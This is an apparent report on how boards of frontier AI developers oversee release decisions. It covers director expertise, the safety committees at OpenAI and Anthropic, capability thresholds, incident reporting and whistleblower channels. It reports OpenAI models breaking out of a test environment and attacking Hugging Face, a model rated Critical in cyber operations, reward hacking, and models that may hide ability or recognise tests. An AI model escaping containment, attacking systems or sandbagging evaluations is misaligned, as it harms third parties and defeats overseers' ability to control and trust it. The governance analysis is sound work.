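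These findings may be compatible, because replacing directors who know nothing about banking with a few who do could reduce losses, while filling a mixed board with bankers could increase them. None of the studies tests this directly. The definition of expertise also matters. Another study of US banks in the same crisis measured expertise as directors' average years of banking experience, and Minton and colleagues noted in their draft that its results were very different from theirs.

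### Why comparisons between companies can mislead

All these banking studies are observational, meaning that nobody assigned directors to banks at random. A bank that wants to take risks may recruit financial experts to help. For that reason, Minton and colleagues warned in their draft against reading their results as proof of cause.

The distortion can be large enough to reverse a result. In an invented example, 100 companies are attractive targets for hackers and 100 are not. Having a cybersecurity expert on the board halves the yearly chance of a breach, from 20% to 10% at the targets and from 4% to 2% at the other companies. Because they know the danger, 80 of the targets appoint an expert, but only 10 of the others do. About 9.1% of the 90 companies with experts then suffer a breach each year, compared with about 6.9% of the 110 without. A researcher who did not know which companies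 were targets would wrongly conclude that experts increase the risk.

Expert directors can also look more effective than they are because of which companies recruit them. CFI.co's *Boards and AI* (2026) reports research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital. Companies whose boards had digital and AI expertise were 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, and companies without it were 3.8 points below. Profitable companies may find it easier to recruit such directors. Even if the directors caused the difference, their ability to raise profits is not evidence that they would recognise a dangerous model.

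Studies of this kind could adjust for differences between companies, such as risk appetite, but only if someone has measured them. They also need many failures to compare, and frontier AI has not had many.

### What remains of "diversity trumps ability"

Cognitive diversity means differences in knowledge, methods and ways of framing a problem. Its best-known defence is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The theorem concerns a problem with finitely many possible solutions, one of which is best. Each solver starts from some solution and either improves it or gets stuck. Members of a group take turns until none of them can improve the result.

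The theorem assumes that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point. It also assumes that whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one type of solver can improve it, and that a single type has the highest average score. Under these assumptions, if the pool of candidates is large enough, a sufficiently large group drawn from it at random will beat an equally large group of its best individuals.

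An invented example shows why. Four plans for protecting a model are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a team is equally likely to start from any of them. Ana can turn the plans worth 1 and 2 into the best plan, but she sees no way to improve the plan worth 3. Ben can improve only the plan worth 3, which he turns into the best. Alone, Ana averages 3.75 points and Ben averages 2.75. If the pool contains many people who think exactly like Ana, the seven best candidates will all think like her, and together they will still average 3.75. A group that includes both Ana and Ben will always reach 4.

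In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has little content, because the best individuals lose only by being copies of one another, while the assumptions guarantee that somebody else can help whenever they get stuck. She also found an error in the original statement, which an extra assumption repairs. Page replied that the theorem shows diverse groups do better under certain conditions, not always. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem and Landemore's epistemic argument* (2023), Álvaro Romaniega also argued that the conclusion depends on those identical copies, and that changing the assumptions gives a similar theorem in which ability beats diversity.

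The critics are right that the theorem does not show that a board should prefer diverse candidates to able ones. Seven seats may also be too few for a random draw to work. If only one candidate in twenty thinks like Ben, seven people drawn at random will include someone like him about 30% of the time, so a board does better to look for such a person deliberately.

A larger difficulty is that solvers in the theorem never make a solution worse, and the group accepts every real improvement. On a board, Ben might be the only person who sees the flaw, and he would still have to convince six directors like Ana. He might also be wrong. This problem of demonstrability is another reason to appoint a second person who can follow his argument.

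On a seven-person board, a second machine-learning researcher from the same laboratory will probably add less than a researcher trained elsewhere or a specialist in biological weapons or accident investigation. The new director must still be good at some part of the problem. A nominating committee could start by asking which mistake all the current directors would be likely to miss.

### Women on boards and the McKinsey results

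Demographic diversity is a separate question, because a man and a woman with the same training and career may overlook the same problems. Most of the research on it concerns profit. Corinne Post and Kris Byron combined 140 studies in *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance* (2015) and found that the share of women on a board correlated at about 0.05 with accounting returns and about 0.01 with stock-market performance. Jan Luca Pletzer and colleagues combined 20 studies covering 3,097 companies in *Does Gender Matter?* (2015) and found a correlation of 0.01, which they could not distinguish from zero. Even a correlation of 0.05 would account for only about 0.25% of the variation in accounting returns between companies.

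McKinsey has published much more striking results in a series of reports linking the ethnic diversity of companies' executives to higher profits. In *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* (2024), Jeremiah Green and John Hand tried to reproduce these results with data on S&P 500 companies and found no statistically significant relationship. Because the McKinsey reports covered executives, they would be weak evidence about boards even if the results had been reproduced.

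None of this work measures how well directors judge risk. Post and Byron come closest, finding that boards with more women tended to do more monitoring, but more monitoring is not necessarily better. The earlier finding that groups with more women score higher on collective intelligence doesn't help much either, because independent researchers have had a lot of trouble reproducing it. Fairness or public legitimacy may be a good reason for a board to recruit more widely, especially when it decides what risks other people must bear, but these studies are not grounds for expecting safer releases.

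### Who sits on the two safety committees

OpenAI and Anthropic have made different choices. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists the first four members of its committee in the table and their positions at the time. The researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Reuters identified the two members of Anthropic's committee from the filing that preceded the company's stock-market listing in November 2026. The last column is an inference from the members' careers.

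| Company | Member | Background | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Zico Kolter (chair) | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Whether an evaluation is sound |
| OpenAI | Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora | Software products |
| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Security threats |
| OpenAI | Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Legal duties and disclosure |
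| OpenAI | Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, on OpenAI's staff from 2017 to 2021 | Whether a model might escape control |
| Anthropic | Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Evidence for launching a risky product |
| Anthropic | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and former deputy White House chief of staff | Finance and government |

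OpenAI's committee has more technical knowledge, but until Christiano arrived, Kolter was its only machine-learning specialist, so the other members had no second specialist to check his views against. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, estimates he called subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

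Neither member of Anthropic's committee is a machine-learning specialist. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, which is experience that most directors lack. He is used to a system in which a company must produce evidence before it may sell a product. But evaluations of frontier models often lack the established rules that drug trials have for what counts as success. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is on the full board and knows the technology well, but he runs the company that the committee oversees. The two members must therefore rely on staff or outside advisers for technical questions.

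Expertise did not protect OpenAI from a serious incident in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the public does not know whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the models. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the members misjudged the evidence or never saw it.

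### Customers, overlapping boards and dependence on management

A director can meet the formal definition of independence and still have reasons to please the company. According to Not For Private Gain, two recent additions to OpenAI's boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are such large customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. A customer may want the newest model quickly and may not want to fall out with its supplier. But an unsafe model would also harm the customer, so the tie alone does not show whether such a director would favor speed or caution. OpenAI's board decides for itself whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence, and Not For Private Gain wants it to publish the standard it uses.

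OpenAI also has two boards with nearly the same members. The nonprofit's board is supposed to oversee the company, including through the safety committee. But when Not For Private Gain wrote its report, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the others were overseeing themselves. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October 2025. Christiano seems to fill that place, since Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

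At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors, though Anthropic says they consult the company. This separation is stronger than OpenAI's but has some gaps. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and Reuters reports that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The seven founders can also dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, so directors appointed by the Trust could reasonably be unsure how far to challenge the company.

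Strict independence can leave a board with less expertise, however. Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) found in *Boards of Banks* that bank directors in 90 countries were highly independent but had limited experience of banking. The trade-off is harder in frontier AI because many of the people who understand the models best have worked for the few companies that build them. A rule against former employees would have excluded Christiano. It is probably better to accept such a person, require full disclosure of any remaining shares, and appoint another expert with no history at the company.

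A board's dependence on management is harder to remove by choosing different directors. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had met no resistance, so its members do use their authority. But part-time directors without staff can act only on problems that others report to them, and at present those reports usually come from people who work for the chief executive.

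## Fixing thresholds and powers before a decision arises

A lay board can contribute most to a release decision months before management asks for one. Before a launch date is set, directors can decide how much danger they will accept, what evidence would satisfy them and who may refuse a release. A few days before launch, management has usually answered those questions itself. Fixing a rule in advance gives the board the simpler job of checking whether the company did what it promised, and any director with the rule and the test log can do much of that. But the company can still rewrite the rule, or its models can reach a level of danger for which it has not yet written one.

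### Why a rule is easier to judge than a result

When a director asks an engineer in January how many attempts make a fair test, the engineer has little reason to slant the answer. In March, after ten days of testing and with a launch waiting, the same engineer knows which answer the chief executive wants. Asking in January also gives the board time to consult people at a university or another laboratory, who can judge a rule without seeing the company's confidential results.

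Fixing the rule early also removes a source of error that involves no dishonesty. Suppose Norvane, the invented developer whose memo appeared earlier, has four defensible ways to score its weapons-planning test, and each would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. If Norvane commits to one method beforehand, the risk of a wrong clearance is 20%. If it tries all four and uses the most favourable, a dangerous model passes whenever at least one method clears it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, if the methods err independently. Methods applied to the same test would partly agree, so the real figure would be below 59%, but never below 20%. For much the same reason, drug regulators expect companies to name a trial's main measure before the trial begins.

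Directors who can't assess a test result may also fail to see that a threshold is too high, and a rule written for last year's model may not cover what this year's can do. So the board needs outside advice on the rules and the freedom to be stricter than they require when it is worried about a model.

### Turning a threshold into a rule

Two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is "able to help a novice build a biological weapon." For a board to use a capability threshold like this, it must also specify what evidence counts, which safeguard the threshold triggers, who decides, and what the default is in unclear cases. Norvane's rule might look like this.

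| Part of the rule | Norvane's wording (invented) | What the directors had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "The model can complete the weapons-planning task written by our outside biologists." | Whether this is the harm they most want to prevent |
| Evidence | "Testers make at least 59 attempts on the version proposed for release, with the tools a real attacker would have. Every attempt counts. One confirmed success puts the model above the threshold." | How often a model may succeed before the company treats it as dangerous |
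| Safeguard | "Above the threshold, we release nothing until an outside team has spent six weeks trying, and failing, to get the task past our filters." | How much delay and expense they will accept |
| Who decides | "The head of testing reports directly to the safety committee, which decides. The chief executive may speak but not vote." | Whom they trust with the decision |
| Unclear evidence | "If testing is unfinished, the specialists disagree, or the model may have recognised the test, we treat it as above the threshold." | Who bears the cost of doubt |
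| Changes | "A change takes effect after 90 days and never applies to a model already in testing." | How hard it should be to change their minds |

The number 59 comes from a choice that lay directors can make. Norvane's directors decided to accept no more than a 5% chance of clearing a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average. Such a model fails any single attempt with probability 0.95, so it fails *n* attempts in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, and 59 is the smallest *n* that brings this below 5%. The same 5% limit would require 29 attempts for a model that succeeds one time in ten, and 299 for one that succeeds one time in a hundred. The 20 attempts in Norvane's original memo are too few for any of these success rates.

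Before the directors adopt the rule, they should know that it could also block a much less dangerous model than the one they had in mind. A model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts would still produce at least one success in 59 attempts about 45% of the time, and Norvane would then have to hold it back. If the rule instead required 93 attempts and allowed one success, it would give the same protection against the more dangerous model, and the chance of holding back the milder one would fall to about 24%. Some directors might still refuse to release a model that has planned a weapon even once, and statistics can't show that this choice is wrong.

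All these figures assume that the attempts were a fair test. If the testers gave the model poor instructions, or the model hid its ability, 299 failures would be no more reassuring than 20. The rule therefore specifies the attacker's tools and needs a default for unclear evidence. The default is probably the most valuable line for a non-technical board, because it requires management to remove the doubt and lets directors delay a release without winning a technical argument. Without a default, companies tend to resolve doubts in favour of the launch, because it has a date and a budget.

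The board can also name someone who may shut a model down during an incident without waiting for a vote. Companies that use AI but don't develop it can write similar rules on a smaller scale. A bank's board might allow a model to draft loan refusals but not to send them, set the error rate at which staff must switch it off, and give one manager the authority to do so.

### What OpenAI's safety committee may do

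A rule is of little use if the people meant to apply it lack the power to do so. OpenAI had to put much of that power in writing in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected to the change, and OpenAI accepted conditions from both.

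Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the nonprofit's safety committee the right to approve what the company does on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even where the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

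That last power suits lay directors because a committee member who is not persuaded by an evaluation does not have to prove that the model has crossed a threshold. The clause lets the committee be stricter than the framework but does not let it waive a threshold. However, when OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, it also made the committee responsible for approving the framework, so a committee that wanted to be more lenient could approve a weaker one.

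On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter also requires directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore may not argue for a launch on the grounds that a competitor is about to take the company's customers. But the director could still argue for a hasty launch by claiming that the mission will suffer if a less careful laboratory takes the lead.

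The duty's scope depends on what counts as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain's review of the agreements notes that the attorneys general included all actions and decisions of the committee's members, so anything the committee takes up is covered. Coverage is less certain for issues that never reach the committee. If management halves a testing period and calls this a schedule change, someone must first recognise it as a safety decision. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety issue, nor has it published its contract with the committee or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

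The memorandum also lets the committee's chair, who sits only on the nonprofit's board, attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and receive whatever that board receives, along with any further material on safety. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks dedicated staff, as the public evidence suggests, the nonprofit's directors have the authority to demand some, though most of them are also directors of the company that would have to pay.

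Changing these powers is harder than changing an ordinary board policy. Under its memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI must give notice before it makes a material change to the committee's authority. It must give at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar promise of advance notice of significant governance changes. California's memorandum does not require notice of changes to the safety framework, and OpenAI can still change the thresholds that the committee applies without telling either attorney general first.

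### What Anthropic's trust can and cannot do

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have a different duty. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The filing's description of this duty makes no exception for safety decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the company warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. Directors may therefore put safety before profit, but the duty doesn't oblige them to in any particular case.

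Anthropic acknowledges this gap in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains that the law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. The company created the trust to provide some of that accountability. The trust can elect and remove most of the directors through a special class of shares that carries no right to profits, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

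A company owned by the seven founders holds a second special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can outvote all the other shareholders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that this will remain true however many ordinary shares the public buys.

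The trust has no published power to refuse a release or dismiss the chief executive. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, but they can presumably ignore the advice. If the trustees thought an imminent release was reckless and the directors disagreed, the trustees could then only try to replace directors before the release. In the same situation, OpenAI's committee could withhold its approval. The trust's power to replace directors is better suited to a slower problem, such as a board that has been too compliant for a year. It may still affect a single release indirectly, because directors know the trust can remove them.

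The trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is vacant. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, before the share sale, three of the seven directors' seats were held by directors elected by shareholders and three by directors elected by the trust, while the trust's fourth seat was vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it.

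That makes the fourth seat unusually important. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. According to the filing, though, the trust generally has the authority to elect all the directors in its class. If it needed someone else's consent to fill one of those seats, it could count on only three of the seven directors. Thezvi also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. The trust agreement, which would show exactly how, is not public, as loops points out.

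The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, does not mention any power for Anthropic's safety and risk committee to stop a release. A committee's charter, the document that sets out its duties, should state whether the committee decides or only advises, whether the head of testing can report to it without going through the chief executive, and whether it can hire its own experts. If the charter leaves those points open, the members should get them settled before the next release, before anyone knows whom the answers will inconvenience.

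At some other developers, one or two people can overrule any such arrangement. Mark Zuckerberg's shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's two founders also hold shares with extra votes. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in 2026 in a way that concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times. A shareholder who can replace the whole board can also replace a safety committee that refuses a release, regardless of the committee's charter. Anthropic's founders cannot do this by an ordinary vote, because the trust elects most of the directors.

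### The White House accord and two sets of legal rules

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The two-page accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company repairs any faults. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the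 problems they find.

This arrangement is useful to a lay director because the committee gets reports from three groups with different positions. If the engineers report that a control works and the outside auditor disagrees, the committee learns of a problem it could not have found alone. This helps only if the three reports don't all rest on the same test results. Mascellino's account also mentions no level of danger at which a company must stop and no power for the committee to halt a release, so a company could set up all four layers and still leave those decisions to the chief executive.

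The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Its effect so far is hard to determine. Anthropic's filing of 26 October describes a board committee of roughly the right kind, but doesn't show that the accord prompted it, and OpenAI's committee is two years older.

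California's SB 53, passed in 2025, legally requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make an important change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't require the board to approve the framework. Management can therefore make promises to the state on the company's behalf that the board has never discussed.

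The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is more specific about boards. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. They must also make senior managers responsible for handling those risks, and give the people involved enough staff, money and information. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with a European law that is binding.

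California enforces a company's written promises, which gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. OpenAI may have responded to that incentive. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The group says the older framework commits OpenAI to work with outside testers, while the newer one provides only that it "may" seek their input. The older framework applies to models used inside the company, and the newer one mostly to those released outside it.

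A company may reasonably keep its legal minimum separate from more ambitious goals that it expects to revise. But OpenAI's directors now have two frameworks to apply, and the stricter one appears harder to enforce. They could make it easier to enforce by treating it as binding on management and requiring a recorded board vote for any exception.

### When the company changes the rule

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

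There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous models a few months later from less careful companies. Anthropic seems to take a similar view of slowing down generally. On thezvi's reading of the share filing, it will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. The blogger, who is critical of this position, also thinks the filing understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

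The new condition is also much harder for a lay board to apply. Directors can find out whether required safeguards are in place by asking for the list and checking who signed it off. Whether the company has a significant lead depends on what its rivals have built in secret, and the executives who estimate the lead are the ones who want to continue. The condition also stops applying when the race is closest, when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest. A board that accepts the competitive argument could at least decide beforehand what counts as a significant lead, and ask someone outside the company to judge whether it has one.

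A company can also drop a promise with less notice, as an earlier change at Anthropic shows. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time any of its models reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025 with third-level protections, after tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Its framework then gave broad capability thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning tests the company had promised.

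Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also pointed to its published record of earlier versions. Obsolete found that the main version history did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. A director who read only the version history would have missed the change. When approving a new framework, boards can ask for a list of every promise dropped from the old one.

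### When the company has not written the rule yet

OpenAI had a similar difficulty in 2026, at a higher level of danger. Its Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for Critical, the level for the most dangerous abilities, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain reports that the company then designated its model Astra as Critical in cyber operations without having added the safeguards. The group says the framework also calls for stopping further development once a model reaches Critical. OpenAI had paused some work on Astra as it approached the level, but restarted its largest training run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon.

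OpenAI had said on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework to match and slow its training in the meantime. By then it had made a preliminary finding that Astra might be Critical, and its models had attacked Hugging Face. The measures for Astra included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger protection against model theft and more monitoring. The group credits OpenAI with recognising the problem but objects to the order of events, and describes the safeguards as "improvised at the moment of need".

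Not For Private Gain campaigns for tighter control of OpenAI. An improvised safeguard may be a good one, because engineers who have studied Astra know more about how to contain it than anyone could have known in April 2025, when OpenAI last revised the framework. But the lack of an earlier promise is a serious loss for a board. Its members had nothing to compare the safeguards with, so they had to decide under time pressure, and on management's advice, whether the measures were sufficient. An advance rule should spare them that technical judgement.

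Companies will keep facing this problem, because it is hard to specify protections against an ability that no model has yet shown. A board can deal with it by requiring the company to treat the current level as the limit until safeguards for the next level have been written and approved. Directors can apply this rule without technical knowledge, since they only have to check whether approved safeguards exist. To keep the limit from causing an unplanned halt, they could require management to submit safeguards for the next level as soon as a model comes within an agreed distance of it.

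Frameworks can also go out of date because nobody revises them. OpenAI's framework calls for a review at least once a year, but it was 17 months old when Not For Private Gain wrote its report. It still described the company as it was before the restructuring, and it did not mention the safety committee's most important power, which was to require safeguards or stop a release.

OpenAI already has to notify California's attorney general before it changes that power. Its board could give the same notice before changing the thresholds, and Anthropic's board could promise similar notice to its trust. Both boards could delay changes long enough for someone outside management to read the new version and object.

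## Making sure bad news reaches the board

Directors can't act on a threshold if they never hear that a model has crossed it. Most of what a board learns has passed through several people, each of whom decided what to pass on. Directors without technical training can do more about this than about the quality of an evaluation, because they can decide who must tell whom, and how quickly, without understanding a model. At OpenAI in 2026, staff noticed a warning sign more than six weeks before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, and the public still does not know whether any director heard about it in time.

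### How a warning gets lost

Suppose an engineer at Norvane, the invented developer, writes on Monday, "The model reached a server we had closed to it. We don't know how." By Wednesday the team leader has blocked the route and reports "unexpected network access, now fixed". The head of research, who has forty such items to summarise that month, files this one under "minor infrastructure issues, resolved". The board's slide shows a green circle beside "test environment".

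At the first step, the team leader left out the most important fact, that the engineers did not know how the model got in, because the problem seemed to be over. The head of research had no reason to ask. People also dislike delivering bad news even when they are not to blame for it, a tendency the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called the MUM effect in 1970. Executives have stronger motives for leaving things out, and nearly all the security chiefs whom Lowry and colleagues asked suspected some of their peers of doing this.

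If a warning must pass through five people, and each passes it on in recognisable form 80% of the time, the board hears it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A second route with two people in it would deliver 64% of warnings. With both routes open, the board would hear at least one version 76% of the time, provided that the routes fail independently, which they won't if both go through the same executive.

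### Events that must be reported, and by when

A reporting trigger is an event that staff must report to a named person within a fixed time, whether or not they think it matters. An engineer should be able to recognise one within a minute. "A serious safety incident" is a poor trigger because people can spend days arguing about what counts as serious. "A model reaches any system that its testers meant to keep it out of" is better because it leaves much less room for disagreement.

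The deadline for reporting an event should run from when any employee first notices it, since confirming the cause can take weeks. A first report can be two sentences long, even if nobody understands what happened. For the worst events, 24 hours is a reasonable limit for telling the chair of the safety committee. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A board with slower rules could learn of an incident after the state does.

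The board should also not have too many triggers. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, as a common problem in training and testing. If every attempt went to the directors, they would soon stop reading the reports. Norvane could report each successful break-out within a day and put failed attempts in a monthly count. A lay director could then ask why the count rose from 30 to 300, even without being able to judge any single attempt.

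The head of testing could also sign a monthly statement that no other trigger event had occurred. Without it, directors cannot tell a month with no other events from one in which events went unreported. Signing a false statement is also much more serious than leaving an event off a slide.

### The three lines model

Triggers work only if someone who does not run the tests checks that staff obey them. Many companies use the three lines model for this, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the staff who do the work and manage its risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff who advise them, set standards and challenge their decisions. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board. They provide assurance, which is an independent judgement that controls are working or that a claim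 is true.

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In his version, research and product teams form the first line and are responsible for the risks of the models they build. Specialists in risk management and compliance form the second, and an internal audit team forms the third. He argues that this arrangement would expose risks that each team had assumed another was covering, and give the board a source of information besides management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he adds that auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. He warns that auditors can lose their independence from senior management, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice.

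A chief risk officer whose pay and job depend on the chief executive will find it hard to report that a launch the chief executive favours is unsafe. For the officer to report to the board in practice, and not just on the organisation chart, the directors must approve the officer's appointment, pay and any dismissal, and must receive the officer's reports before management can edit them. The same applies to the head of internal audit. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. This arrangement is normal for risk staff, but it means the committee needs its own access to the group's advice, including advice that the leadership rejected.

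Banks had all three lines before 2008, and many failed anyway. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

### Evidence on risk officers at banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tried to measure the status of risk management within banks. Their index covered more than 70 large American bank holding companies from the mid-1990s to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

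Banks with a high score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market. Across the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with less exposure to extreme losses in the next. Minton and colleagues found that banks with more financial experts on their boards fared worse in the same crisis, so a powerful risk officer may help a bank in a way that an expert director does not.

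However, a cautious bank may be more likely both to appoint a strong risk officer and to make safer loans, and lagging the index by a year does not rule that out. The index also measures rank and pay more directly than reporting lines. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and profitability in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This too is a correlation, and it concerns losses to shareholders, not harm to outsiders, but it is still the best available reason to think that the reporting line itself matters.

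### Private meetings, employee channels and staff for the committee

In a private session, the committee meets with safety staff with no other executives in the room. New York Stock Exchange rules already require audit committees to meet separately with internal auditors. The committee should hold these sessions at every regular meeting, because if they happen only on request, the request will look like an accusation. Directors don't need to ask technical questions. They can ask the staff which decision they would reverse, what management cut from the board paper, and what has surprised the testers since the last session. The committee should also keep AI note-taking tools out of the room. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) warns that people who know a tool is recording their remarks may censor themselves.

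Private sessions reach senior staff, but a junior engineer also needs a way to report a concern without going through the manager who caused it, and protection from punishment for doing so. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal channel to employees who work on serious risks, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Three months can be too long for an urgent report to wait, so a board could have such reports sent straight to the committee's chair. The law protects disclosures to public authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but does not give the same protection to disclosures to outside researchers.

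That gap mattered at OpenAI, which fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by Korbak's account, OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. She attributes this to access she was given for recruiting, which the IT department failed to remove. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages with an outside researcher to disappear.

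OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider settle the matter. Companies need to protect their secrets, and safety researchers can break legitimate rules.

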